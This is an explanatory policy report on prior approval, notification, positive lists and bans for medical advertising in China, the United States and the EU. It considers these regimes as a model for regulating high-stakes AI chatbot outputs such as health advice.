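# Prior approval of medical advertising as a model for governing high-stakes AI outputs

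## What does it mean to approve medical advertising in advance?

Prior approval of medical advertising, also called pre-clearance, means that a company may not publish an advertisement for a medicine or other health product until a designated body has approved it. The usual alternative is review after publication, in which a regulator or court may order an advertisement withdrawn or punish the company. China requires prior approval for most drug and device advertisements, the United States relies mainly on review after publication, and the European Union leaves much of the choice to its member states. Artificial intelligence chatbots now answer the public's questions about illness and medicines, and a government that wanted to check those answers in advance could use prior approval of medical advertising as a model.

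### Why medicine gets special treatment

Most advertisements need nobody's permission, but the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to think of medicine differently. His *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) explained the special economic problems of medical care as responses to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether a treatment will work. The paper covered the whole medical-care industry, but the second uncertainty matters a great deal for advertising. Someone who takes a pill for back pain and feels better two weeks later cannot tell whether the pill helped, because back pain often eases without treatment. Experience therefore does much less to correct false claims about pills than about products like raincoats, since a buyer soon finds out whether a raincoat keeps the rain off.

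Buyers also read more into medical advertisements than the evidence may support. In a survey reported in *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, 45.7% of respondents thought that at least one of three adverts implied that human trials had proved the product works. The share was 53.9% among people who knew little about supplements and 28.2% among those who knew a lot. Of all respondents, 74.1% would consider the adverts unfair and misleading if research had not proved the effect. These answers concern impressions of three adverts, not purchases.

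Better evidence that advertising changes what people take comes from prescription drugs in the United States, where companies may advertise them to the general public (direct-to-consumer advertising). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 64 articles and dissertations on the subject in *Prescription Drugs* (2006). Consumer surveys found that between 2 and 7 percent of people who saw such advertising asked for the drug and were prescribed it. One study of 64 drugs found a median increase of $2.20 in sales for each dollar spent on advertising. The GAO judged the effect on patients to be mixed, since some people saw a doctor about an undiagnosed condition, while others got the advertised drug when an alternative might have suited them better. A government that bans this advertising avoids that harm but also loses the benefit of people seeking care for undiagnosed conditions.

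Medical advertising can do grave harm, since a wrong medicine can injure and a useless one can keep a sick person from getting treatment that works. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's code on medicines for human use, states that advertising even of non-prescription medicines could affect public health if it were "excessive and ill-considered". It also states that people need full and comprehensible information to use medicines correctly.

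Unlike most trades, medicine also has an official text to check claims against. Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator examines the trial evidence and approves a document that states what the medicine is for and what its risks are. This document is called the labeling in the US, the summary of product characteristics in the EU and the instructions for use in China; this report uses "approved label" for all three. The advertising rules of the EU directive, which begin at *Article 86*, require every part of an advertisement to comply with the approved label. A reviewer checking a claim that a tablet prevents migraine therefore doesn't need to run a trial or reassess the literature, and can look up whether the label covers preventing migraine, only relieving it, or neither.

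### Medicines, devices and supplements

The rules depend on the type of product. Patients can get prescription medicines only through a doctor or another qualified prescriber. Non-prescription, or over-the-counter, medicines can be bought without a prescription, though sometimes only in pharmacies. Article 88 of the EU directive describes them as products designed for use without a doctor to diagnose, prescribe or monitor, with a pharmacist's advice if necessary.

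Advertising rules for medical devices, from thermometers to pacemakers, often resemble those for medicines, but the advertising is checked against a different document. The EU and the United States class dietary supplements, such as vitamins, minerals and plant extracts, as food, so a company can usually sell one without first proving to a regulator that it works, and there is no approved label to check its advertising against. Regulators of supplements therefore concentrate on health claims, which are statements that a food or supplement affects health. Some substances can be either a medicine or a supplement. Many countries, for example, treat vitamin D as a prescription medicine at high doses and as a supplement at low ones.

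### Four instruments

The strictest control short of a ban is to require companies to submit each advertisement and wait for approval before using it. According to EUPATI's *European Legislation*, a training text from a patient-education organisation, France's national medicines agency must approve each medicine advertisement in advance, whether it is aimed at the public or health professionals. The approval document is called a "visa". Germany is subject to the same EU directive but does not require companies to get approval or send their advertising to the authorities.

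Notification sits between the French and German positions. The company must send its material to the regulator at or near publication but need not wait for a reply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way for most prescription drug advertising. According to the FDA's *Advertising & Promotional Labeling Questions and Answers*, a company files its final material with Form 2253 when the advertisement first appears. Filing gives the agency a copy it can use as a basis for later action, but officials may not read it. The GAO found in 2006 that the FDA reviewed only a small portion of the consumer material it received.

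Under a positive list, the regulator approves health claims instead of individual advertisements, and companies may make only the claims on the list. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012) contains such a list for foods, including supplements. One entry reads "Calcium is needed for the maintenance of normal bones", and a company may use it only for a food that contains enough calcium to count as a source of it. Some entries have more detailed conditions. A seller of activated charcoal may claim that it reduces excessive flatulence after eating only if each portion contains 1 gram and the seller tells the buyer to take 1 gram at least half an hour before the meal and another gram shortly after it. Any company whose product meets the conditions can use the claim in as many advertisements as it likes.

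The strictest control is an outright ban. Article 88 of the EU directive requires member states to prohibit advertising of prescription-only medicines to the general public, even when the advertisement is accurate. The ban began with television, in a 1989 broadcasting directive, and the EU later extended it to other media. It seems likely to continue, because the proposal for a new medicines directive kept it, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU pharmaceutical law reform key changes on advertising of medicinal products*. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that the new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most of the reform applies from December 2028.

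Governments combine bans with prior approval in different ways. The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public but exempts industry vaccination campaigns that national authorities have approved. China also bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, and it requires approval for the advertisements that companies place in medical journals.

### What approval of an item presupposes

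Approving each item works only under certain conditions, which the Chinese rules illustrate. *Pharmaceutical advertising regulation and medical device advertising in China*, by the law firm CMS, describes these rules in some detail.

One condition of prior approval is that the advertisement stays fixed. A Chinese regulator approves particular words and images, and the company may not edit, splice or otherwise modify them without applying again. If the advertisement could change after approval, the company could broadcast a version that the regulator had never reviewed.

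Prior approval also requires an identified applicant. For a medicine, this is the holder of the drug licence, an authorised distributor or, if the drug comes from abroad, the Chinese agent. The regulator therefore knows whom to question or punish, and the applicant's business is at stake.

The regulator needs a reference to check the text against, which for medicines is the approved label. CMS notes that when a Chinese advertisement mentions a drug's uses or pharmacological action, the content must stay within the instructions for use that the national regulator approved. For a device, the reference is the registration certificate or the registered product instructions.

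Finally, somebody must be able to compare the published version with the approved one. In China, a medical advertisement has to display the approval number that the authorities issued for it. An inspector who sees a poster in a pharmacy can use the number to find the approved text and compare the two. Without this check, a company could get a cautious text approved and then publish one with stronger claims.

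The other instruments require less than prior approval. Under notification, someone must submit a finished text, but no official has to rule on it. A positive list fixes the wording of a claim but not the rest of the advertisement, so one decision can cover any number of advertisements. To enforce a ban, an official only needs to recognise that a text promotes a forbidden product and find whoever published it.

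### Generative systems

A generative system is an AI system that composes new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A chatbot, the familiar example, is built around a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could follow. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The finished answer is called an output, and it usually did not exist until the user asked for it.

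The same question can receive different answers because the system usually picks each word by weighted chance. If the model gives "usually" a probability of 60% and "sometimes" 30%, the answer will contain "sometimes" fairly often, and everything after it will build on that choice. An answer with only twenty points at which two continuations are equally likely has more than a million possible versions. Most of them will mean much the same thing, but one may leave out a warning that another includes. Developers can reduce this variation by making the system always pick the most likely word, but a good deal would remain. The model responds to its whole input, including the user's earlier messages, instructions from the company that runs the service, and any web pages the system has fetched, so two people who type the same question may give it quite different input. Developers also replace their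 models, sometimes every few months.

### High-stakes outputs

An output is high-stakes when a person is likely to act on it and a mistake could do serious harm that is hard to undo. Examples include answers to health questions, such as how much of a medicine to give a child or whether chest pain can wait until Monday, and advice in a crisis, such as to a person thinking of suicide. Legal and financial advice also qualify, because a tenant who misses an appeal deadline may lose a home and one bad transfer can empty a pension. In all these areas the user is badly placed to judge the answer, much as a patient is badly placed to judge a pill. The areas differ more in what a reviewer could check an answer against. Medicines have approved labels. Law has statutes and judgments, but somebody has to interpret them for each case. No official document sets out the right reply to a particular person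 in despair.

Using the advertising regimes as a template would mean sorting AI outputs by subject and applying one of the four instruments only to the sensitive categories. A regulator might approve individual answers about a medicine, require developers to file copies of them, publish a list of permitted statements, or forbid chatbots to recommend prescription drugs at all. Governments would borrow the method more than the law, because existing advertising law would not cover many of these outputs. Article 86 of the EU directive covers activity "designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of medicinal products". It excludes correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine, and a chatbot's reply to someone who asks about side effects is close to that.

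The method does not transfer easily either. An AI output has no fixed text before the user asks for it. The applicant could be the model's developer or the clinic, shop or insurer that built a service on the model. Any inspector can read an advertisement in a pharmacy, but an output appears on one person's screen in a private conversation, with no approved version to compare it with.

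## How does China approve each advertisement before it runs?

China's Advertising Law requires government review before publication of advertisements for a limited group of goods and services that affect people's health. Ma (2026), in *低俗广告不能出现一次热议一次，要让品牌不敢发、不能发、不想发*, a commentary on vulgar advertising, gives medical services, medicines, medical devices, pesticides, veterinary drugs and health foods as examples. For most other products, the law relies on agencies and publishers to check advertisements themselves. Ma doubts those checks work, because the interests of brands, agencies and platforms overlap heavily.

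China reviews medicine advertisements under interim measures that the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued on 24 December 2019 and brought into force on 1 March 2020. The measures also cover medical devices, health foods (roughly equivalent to dietary supplements) and foods for special medical purposes, such as formula for patients who cannot digest ordinary meals. Before a government reorganisation in 2018, one agency approved drug advertisements and another policed them, according to *Trends and Developments in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun.

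### From application to approval number

Suppose a company in Shanghai makes a non-prescription antifungal cream and wants to advertise it in a fifteen-second online video. Under the Shanghai market regulator's compliance guidance, *上海市药品、医疗器械、保健食品、特殊医学用途配方食品广告活动合规指引* (November 2025), the company can apply itself, as holder of the product's registration, or hire an agent to do the paperwork. The application goes to the province where the manufacturer is based or, for an imported drug, where its Chinese agent is based.

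Accounts differ on which provincial office decides. CMS, the law firm cited above, says it is the provincial branch of the national drug regulator. In Shanghai, a city with the rank of a province, the market regulator handles all four product groups.

SAMR's *保健食品广告审查实施规范（基本要素）* (2023), a specification for health-food advertisements, describes the application file and quotes the articles that apply to all four groups. The company submits a form and an exact sample of the advertisement it plans to publish. It also submits proof of its legal status, the product's registration documents, label and instructions, the production licence, and evidence for any trademark or patent the advertisement mentions. Shanghai also asks for proof of claims such as a long heritage or a certain number of users.

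The authority then has five working days to accept the file or tell the company, in a single notice, everything that is missing. Shanghai gives the company ten working days to supply the missing material and otherwise treats the application as abandoned. After acceptance, the authority has another ten working days to decide. It charges no fee. For health foods, the specification also rules out site visits, laboratory tests and expert panels, so an official reviews the advertisement by comparing the sample with the documents.

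If the authority refuses, it must give reasons, and the company can ask for an administrative review or go to court. If it approves, it issues an approval number, which expires with the product's registration, filing or production licence, whichever ends first, or after two years if none of these has an end date. Under the old rules the number lasted one year, and Zhong Lun reads the change as a way to spare companies repeated applications.

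Approval of a health-food advertisement is valid throughout China, but it is less clear whether the same is true for medicines. Older rules required a further filing before a drug advertisement could run in another province. SAMR (2018) reduced this step to a signed undertaking, though CMS still describes a filing of this kind. However, the health-food specification bases nationwide validity on a general licensing law, under which a licence is valid everywhere unless the rules behind it set a territorial limit. The same reasoning seems to cover medicines.

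### What the reviewer looks for

The reviewer starts with the approved label. If the cream's label covers only fungal infections, the company can't claim in the video that it also kills bacteria. Shanghai's guidance also bars companies from presenting a pharmacological action as a benefit to the patient, or praising an ingredient to hint at uses that aren't on the label. When the national regulator revises a drug's label, the old text no longer counts as support for a claim.

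The measures ban much ordinary sales language even when it is true. The video may not describe the cream as "safe" or imply that natural ingredients make it so, and it may not mention awards, rankings or a money-back guarantee. It may not frighten viewers into thinking they will fall ill without the product, or use recommendations from doctors, pharmacists, patients or research institutes. The Advertising Law also bans cure rates and comparisons with other medicines.

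The video must show the drug's generic name, its contraindications and adverse reactions, the logo for non-prescription drugs, the approval number, and a sentence telling people to follow the instructions or a pharmacist's guidance. All of this must be legible and stay on screen throughout, even in a fifteen-second video. If the list of contraindications and adverse reactions is too long, Shanghai lets the company show the main ones and refer viewers to the instructions.

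An advertisement that gives only the product's name needs no approval. Shanghai also exempts advertisements that only present the company's image or report a price change, and it does not count one-to-one private messages as advertising.

### How many applications fail

No national count of applications or refusals appears to be public, nor does any official measurement of actual review times. The best official figures come from Shanghai's market regulator and cover 2020, the year the measures took effect. The city received 16,569 applications, about 66 per working day. It accepted 12,712 for review, approved 8,980 and refused 3,707, or about 29% of those it reviewed. Another 3,280 applications lapsed because the companies did not correct their files in time.

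Only about 54% of all applications were approved, but the share of advertisements that eventually passed was probably higher, because each resubmission counts as a new application. The regulator complained that some applicants resubmitted rejected files unchanged. Devices, including contact lenses, thermometers and blood-pressure monitors, made up 89% of applications, and medicines made up about 5%.

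The most common problem, making up 46% of those found, was a claim that went beyond the product's registration or instructions. One company advertised a drug as a broad-spectrum antimicrobial when its label covered only fungi. Another mentioned long sight in an advertisement for contact lenses registered for short sight. Comparing an advertisement with the approved label should catch these errors, which a patient could not easily have spotted.

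Other refusals did less for the public. The regulator objected to an advertisement for a pregnancy test that promised to "test for pregnancy" and give a result in one minute, because the wording did not match the registration, which described a device for detecting the hormone HCG in urine as an aid to diagnosis. The advertisement would hardly have misled a buyer about the test's purpose. A reviewer who compares advertisements with registrations will refuse harmless paraphrases as well as dangerous exaggerations, and the Shanghai total does not separate the two.

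To reduce failed applications, officials in Shaanxi province have since July 2026 shown applicants a pop-up list of 17 common faults before they file online (Wu, 2026, *陕西省增设“三品一械”广告申报合规提示弹窗*). In its 2025 work plan, *2025年全国广告监管工作要点* (2025), SAMR backed a trial of cross-province review of device advertisements around Shanghai and proposed exploring different treatment for different classes of product.

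### Publishing exactly what the regulator approved

Since the company has to publish the approved version unaltered, any change to the video normally means a new application. Taken literally, this would send the company back to the regulator to turn a horizontal picture into a vertical one for a phone screen. Shanghai's guidance therefore lists four kinds of change that need no new approval:

- a different background colour;
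- a different font or font colour;
- a different aspect ratio, or a switch between horizontal and vertical, if the meaning stays the same;
- a new or updated price, shop name, address, telephone number or delivery method, if the details are accurate.

Under the first two exceptions, the company may change the background only if the compulsory warnings remain as visible as before, because a colour can change what people read. Pale grey text on white would break this rule. Unlike the others, the fourth exception, for prices, allows new facts into an approved advertisement. Prices change too often for a ten-day review, and the approved label contains nothing to check them against. If the new price is false, the regulator can act only after publication.

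A regulator in one city can't monitor every screen, so agencies and publishers must inspect the approval document and compare the advertisement with the approved sample. If the two differ or documents are missing, an agency may not design, produce or place the advertisement, and a publisher may not run it. To make the comparison practical, Shanghai began printing a QR code on each approval document in 2020. Anyone handling the advertisement can scan the code to download the approved sample. The city described this as the first such system in the country.

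Internet platforms that only host what others post have a looser duty. They must monitor the advertising on their services and, when they find something illegal, demand a correction, delete it, block it or cut the link. Telecoms companies and the managers of public places must stop illegal advertisements that they know or should know about. A platform can be both a host and a publisher, because SAMR's 2023 rules on internet advertising (*互联网广告管理办法*) treat any business that publishes an advertisement for an advertiser as a publisher. The platform must then compare the advertisement with the sample before running it, as a television station would.

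Authorities do punish breaches of these duties. Zhong Lun describes a seller who claimed that non-medicinal products improved liver function and regenerated bone. The authorities acted against the seller's claims and also fined the platform, because the platform knew or should have known about them and did nothing.

### Penalties

Article 58 of the law (English text in Sabio, *Advertising Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)*) sets the fine for publishing without review at one to three times the cost of the advertisement, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the cost is unknown or implausibly low. In serious cases, these ranges rise to three to five times the cost and 200,000 to 1 million yuan respectively, and the company can lose its business licence. In such cases the reviewing authority also cancels the approval and refuses the company's applications for a year.

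Article 64 penalizes dishonest applicants. A company that hides facts or submits false documents receives a warning and cannot apply again for one year. A company that has won approval by fraud or bribery loses the approval, is fined 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and cannot apply again for three years. For a business that sells mainly through advertising, the three-year ban could cost far more than the fine.

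A Chinese drug company promoted a non-prescription mometasone gel, a steroid for itching skin, on a popular talk show, where actors praised it as colourless, odourless and refreshing. Nobody had approved the advertisement, and it omitted the contraindications, side effects and compulsory warning. The company paid a penalty of 900,000 yuan, which Zhong Lun calls relatively high for this kind of case.

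Most fines are much smaller. Xinhua's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026) reports that market regulators across China dealt with 33,754 illegal advertising cases in the first nine months of 2026 and imposed 165 million yuan in fines and confiscations, or about 4,900 yuan per case. The total covers all advertising, and no separate figure for medicines is available, so the average for drug companies may be higher. Ma, writing about vulgar advertisements, argues that the attention a brand gains can be worth more than even a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. If the same is true of medicines, the threat of refusing future applications may be what keeps companies in the approval system.

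### Prescription drugs, health foods and hospitals

If the cream had been a prescription drug, the video would have been illegal regardless of its content, because prescription drugs may be advertised only in journals that the national health and drug authorities have jointly designated. Advertisements in these journals must state that they are for medical and pharmaceutical professionals only. According to CMS, companies also may not hand out the journals to the public or name an event after a prescription drug. If a drug shares its name with a trademark or its manufacturer, that name may not appear in other media either.

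Health foods go through the same procedure as the cream, with a different reference document. Unlike an American or European supplement, a Chinese health food has a registration certificate or an official filing, and instructions that state its permitted function. The reviewer can compare the advertisement with these much as with a drug label. The advertisement may not mention preventing or treating disease. It must say that the product is not a medicine and cannot replace one, and state whom the product suits and whom it does not. For vitamins and minerals, Shanghai's guidance resembles the EU's positive list, because companies may use standard phrases about what a nutrient does but may not shorten, extend or combine them. Advertisements that use these phrases still need approval.

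Hospitals and clinics have a separate system. Guidance on cosmetic medicine from Beijing's Chaoyang district market regulator (2026) states that only lawfully established medical institutions may advertise medical services. Health authorities approve these advertisements under the 2006 Measures for the Administration of Medical Advertisements, which limit a hospital to eight facts, including its name, address, departments, number of beds and opening hours. Operations and consultations have no approved label, so the reviewer checks most of these facts against the hospital's licence, and the hospital may not make any claims about its treatments.

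### The 2026 draft

On 15 May 2026 SAMR published draft measures to replace the interim ones and invited comments until 15 June. Cisema's *China Proposes Sweeping New Rules for Drugs, Medical Devices, and Special Foods* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, presents the draft as a significant tightening. Some provisions do tighten the rules, but several already exist in the 2019 measures or in local guidance.

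Endorsements are the clearest example. Cisema highlights a ban, also in the 2019 measures, on using the names or images of research institutions, industry associations, health professionals and patients to recommend a product. It has been unclear who counts as an endorser, and Shanghai's guidance gives more detail. A celebrity counts even if the advertisement does not name them, and so does a digital double or an imitation of the celebrity's voice. The advertiser's own staff generally don't count, and neither does an unknown actor who shows how to use the product. The draft would also tighten control of livestreams and of health education that works as disguised advertising.

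The draft would relax the rules on format changes. Companies could use new aspect ratios, font types and background colours without a second review if the compulsory content stayed visible. Changes to prices, contact details or delivery terms would not need a second review either. Shanghai has a similar list, but companies elsewhere cannot rely on it. Unlike Shanghai's list, the draft would also let companies change links and QR codes without a new application.

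With that freedom, the advertiser would be liable for the truth and legality of everything behind a link, including pages on other companies' sites. A linked page that is itself a medical advertisement would need its own approval. Shanghai already applies both rules. If the antifungal video linked to an online pharmacy that promised a cure in three days, the maker of the cream would be responsible for that promise. The maker might have little control over it, since the pharmacy could rewrite the page after the video went live. The reviewer could not have seen the new version, so the draft relies on the advertiser to keep checking the page.

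The draft would also exempt product information that companies must provide, such as the name, price, label, package insert and delivery terms, if they present it objectively on their own websites and apps. The 2023 internet rules already treat this information separately from advertising. Guidance from Shenzhen, *药品、医疗器械、保健食品、特殊医学用途配方食品广告合规指引*, likewise does not count an objective description of a drug's price, ingredients, uses and dosage as advertising. A company could therefore publish the cream's whole label on its own website without approval, but would need approval to add that the cream brings fast relief.

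SAMR had not adopted the draft by 10 November 2026. That day Liu Hui, an official in its advertising department, listed the revised measures among rules the agency still planned to issue (Dai 2026, *应对AI广告新挑战！市场监管总局将出台一批“小快灵”合规指引*). Liu also said that AI had made advertising much faster to produce and let it differ from one viewer to the next, which put considerable pressure on regulators. The draft's lighter treatment would relieve only part of that pressure, because a company could show each viewer a different colour, shape or price under one approval number but would still need a separate application for every new claim about the cream.

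## What does the United States check before publication, and what only afterwards?

In the United States, a company can usually publish a new claim about a prescription drug at once and send the FDA a copy the same day. The agency's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) oversees this material. According to the FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency approves advertisements before use only in rare instances. The office sees some material early because companies ask for advice or a special rule requires them to submit it, but they can nearly always publish without its consent.

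A company that has just won approval for a prescription eczema tablet in the United States may advertise it to patients in magazines, online and on television. Neither China nor the EU permits this.

### When the FDA may require approval

*Misbranded drugs and devices*, section 352 of the U.S. Code's title on food and drugs, bars FDA regulations from requiring prior approval of the content of a prescription drug advertisement "except in extraordinary circumstances". The same limit applies to advertisements for restricted devices, which companies may sell only under special conditions, such as on a doctor's order.

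The FDA has defined those circumstances narrowly for drugs. Its advertising regulation, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, lets the agency require approval of all advertisements for a particular drug only when three conditions are met. First, the company or the FDA has learned that the drug may kill or seriously harm people, and the medical literature has not widely publicised the danger. Second, the head of the FDA has considered the information and told the company to include it in its advertising. Third, the company has not produced an adequate plan for telling doctors within a reasonable time, or has not followed its plan.

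The eczema tablet would therefore need its advertisements approved in advance if, for example, new reports linked it to liver failure and the company did not publicize them. The requirement would end once the danger was widely known. RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a textbook from a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes the power as rarely used. China requires every advertiser to get approval before publishing, while the FDA can require this only of a company that has already failed to warn people.

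Companies must nevertheless apply detailed content rules themselves before they publish. A drug advertisement must give true information about side effects and effectiveness, with a "fair balance" between the two. The regulation lists 20 practices that make an advertisement misleading and 13 more that may do so. For example, a company may not quote an expert's praise and leave out the same expert's later doubts, or present animal results as if they applied to patients.

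If the company breaks them, the law treats its stock of the tablet as "misbranded", including stock it has already shipped to distributors, and selling a misbranded drug is illegal. On paper this is a much heavier sanction than a Chinese fine. In practice the FDA usually starts with a letter, and the GAO distinguishes two kinds:

- In an untitled letter, the FDA asks the company to stop using the advertisement and any others with similar claims.
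- In a warning letter, which it keeps for violations that may lead to further enforcement, the FDA also asks the company to run new advertising that corrects the false impression.

Both ask for a written reply within 14 days, and neither imposes a fine.

### Filing a copy

For most advertisements, the company's only contact with the FDA is to file Form 2253. One FDA web page gives the deadline as "prior to dissemination", but the regulation requires the form when the advertisement is first published.

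A company that changes an advertisement must file again. In 2019, when a federal rule was about to require list prices in television drug advertisements, companies had to refile every spot they altered to add or remove a price. *Volume of FDA filings spiked*, a report in the medical marketing magazine MM+M, gives 3,301 filings for consumer material in June, up from 3,114 a year earlier. An American advertiser that changes its wording can carry on after sending in another form, while a Chinese advertiser must apply again and wait for a decision.

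Because filing does not delay companies, they produce a great deal of material. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) estimates that about 465 firms prepare 49,000 promotional items for consumers each year. That is nearly 200 per working day, about three times the rate at which Shanghai received applications in 2020.

Some advertising is exempt from the content rules too. An advertisement that names the tablet but not its use need not mention risks, an exemption somewhat similar to China's exemption of name-only advertisements from approval. The FDA does not regulate advertisements that describe eczema and tell people to see a doctor but don't name a drug.

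### Asking for advice

A company can also send the FDA a draft and ask for comments. Under the regulation, if the FDA replies in writing that it sees no violation and later changes its mind, it must tell the company and allow a reasonable time for correction before it acts. This gives the company some protection that it doesn't get when the FDA simply doesn't respond to a Form 2253 filing.

The FDA focuses most on launch material, because it forms the public's first impression of a new drug. The maker of the eczema tablet would submit its "core" launch material, the pieces that carry the campaign's main messages. It would mark the source of each claim, normally the approved label or the trials that supported approval. Officials spend five working days checking that the file is complete and then aim to comment within 45 calendar days. Time spent getting advice from other parts of the agency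 does not count towards the 45 days.

Like the Chinese procedure, this one includes a file check, a comparison against the approved label and a deadline. But the Chinese reviewer normally has to decide within ten working days and can refuse, while the American reviewer takes longer and gives only an opinion. In *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics*, the FDA admits that complex submissions have overrun even this longer period and advises companies to allow extra time.

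Snow and Levy (2026), lawyers who advise the industry, write in *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* that companies generally change an advertisement when the FDA raises concerns, even though its advice is not binding, because ignoring it invites enforcement. It is harder to say whether the process prevents misleading advertisements. The GAO studied the FDA's letters in 2006 but did not examine the effect of the agency's comments on drafts.

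### Drugs approved on early evidence

Companies must submit advertising to the FDA before publication if their drug has accelerated approval. This lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, before trials have confirmed that patients live longer or feel better. Exaggerated advertising is especially risky for these drugs because so much about them is still uncertain.

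The eCFR's *Promotional materials* sets two deadlines for biological products, and a parallel rule covers other drugs. While the FDA is still deciding whether to approve the product, the company must submit everything it plans to publish in the first 120 days after approval. After those 120 days, it must normally submit each new item at least 30 days before first use.

This is advance notification rather than prior approval, because the company may publish after 30 days even if the FDA has not replied. However, the FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval for false or misleading promotion, so a company that publishes over the agency's objections risks losing the drug's approval as well as the advertisement.

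### Television advertisements

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA a similar power over television drug advertisements. Under section 353c of the U.S. Code, the agency may require a company to submit an advertisement at least 45 days before broadcasting it, as a script, storyboard, rough cut or finished film. Reviewers may recommend changes that protect consumers or make the advertisement consistent with the approved label.

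The FDA may not order changes, with two exceptions. It may require a specific warning about a serious risk listed on the drug's label if the advertisement would mislead viewers without it. For up to two years after approval, it may also require the advertisement to show the drug's approval date if leaving the date out would mislead viewers. The FDA could not use this section to make the maker of the eczema tablet tone down an exaggerated claim about clearer skin, and would have to object after the broadcast.

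The FDA has never issued a rule to put section 353c into effect. Ryan (2012), in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Implementing Direct-to-Consumer Television Ad Pre-Dissemination Review Program*, reported that the agency had published draft guidance in March 2012 on how it intended to use the power. Snow and Levy add that the FDA never finalised the guidance, which has since disappeared from its website without notice of withdrawal. Many companies voluntarily send the FDA storyboards or rough videos.

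Congress also tried to fund faster advice through fees. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises US statutes, the fee could not exceed $83,000 per advertisement in 2008, and the programme would not begin unless the FDA collected $11.25 million. Reaching that total at the maximum fee would have taken about 136 advertisements, nearly as many as the 146 draft broadcast items the FDA received in 2005. The programme never started because Congress did not pass the necessary spending provision.

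### Supplements and other products

The FDA shares oversight of medical advertising with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans false advertisements for food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, as RAPS notes. Section 352 exempts the required content of prescription drug and restricted device advertisements from the act's special provisions on false advertising. In practice, the FTC takes the lead on advertising for non-prescription medicines, most other devices and supplements. If the eczema treatment were an ordinary non-prescription cream, its maker would file nothing with the FDA and answer mainly to the FTC. The FTC expects a company to have sound scientific evidence for a health claim before making it, but the company need not show anyone that evidence until the FTC asks.

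Under US law, a claim on a supplement's label to treat or cure a disease legally makes the product a drug, and the seller would need drug approval to make that claim. Robertson (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the FDA's recent warning letters, reports that officials search websites, social media and podcasts for such claims about supplements.

In US law, a "health claim" is a statement that links a substance to a lower risk of disease, such as calcium to osteoporosis. This report uses the term more broadly elsewhere. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, a company normally has to petition the FDA, which authorises the claim by regulation if qualified experts largely agree on the evidence. Any company whose product meets the conditions can then use the claim. The FDA thus approves claims in advance, as the EU does with its positive list, although court rulings on free speech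 have forced the FDA to tolerate some claims with weaker evidence if they carry qualifying words.

Structure/function claims, which say that a supplement supports a normal function of the body, such as "calcium builds strong bones", need no approval. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 allows them if the company has evidence that they are truthful and tells the FDA within 30 days after first selling the product with the claim. The label must also say "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease.

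The European Commission approved almost the same sentence about calcium and bones before any company could use it. An American seller can print its version and notify the FDA up to a month later. The American route is faster and covers ingredients that no regulator has assessed, but buyers have to make sense of a disclaimer themselves.

### More material than anyone could read

A filing system works only if somebody reads what companies file. The GAO found that the FDA received about 6,000 final items of consumer material in 1999 and about 21,000 in 2007. In May 2008, the group responsible for reviewing them had seven reviewers, two group leaders and two social scientists. To read everything filed at the 2007 rate, each reviewer would have had to cover about 3,000 items a year, or 12 per working day, on top of the draft material that took up most of their time.

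The FDA's reviewers concentrated on television. Officials said they looked at all 337 final and 146 draft broadcast items in 2005. For everything else, reviewers used their own judgment about what mattered, and the agency did not record which items they had read. The GAO recommended written priorities, systematic screening of new material and a record of what had been reviewed. The health department objected that this would take vastly more staff. By 2008 the FDA had written down its priorities but still did not apply them to everything it received.

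When reviewers did find a violation, the response slowed down. Since January 2002 the FDA's lawyers have had to approve every draft letter, a step meant to show companies that the agency was ready to go to court. The GAO measured the effect on letters about consumer advertising:

| Period | Average time from first draft to letter | Letters per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 2 weeks | 15 to 25 |
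| 2002–2005 | 4 months | 8 to 11 |
| 2006–2007 | over 5 months | 4, then 2 |

These times understate the delay, because the FDA did not record when it spotted a violation and the GAO had to measure from the first draft of each letter. The 19 letters of 2004 and 2005 went out an average of eight months after the advertisements first appeared. By then companies had stopped using more than half of the offending material. Six of the letters asked for corrective advertising, which consumers did not see until at least five months after the letter.

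The slower process is a more convincing explanation for the fall in letters than the argument, recorded by the GAO in 2002, that companies were behaving better. The number dropped when legal review began, and officials said that the review made more work. Repeat offences also count against the idea that companies had improved. Of the 89 drugs whose consumer advertising the FDA objected to between 1997 and 2005, 25 drew more than one letter, sometimes for similar violations.

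### The reversal of September 2025

On 9 September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the health department to make consumer drug advertising disclose more about risks and the FDA to enforce its existing rules. The FDA sent letters the same day. The law firm King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts 74 letters to drug manufacturers over the year, 10 warning letters and 64 untitled letters. The FDA had sent only five of them before 9 September. Sixteen concerned promotion to health professionals, which leaves about 58 to compare with the GAO's figure of two in 2007.

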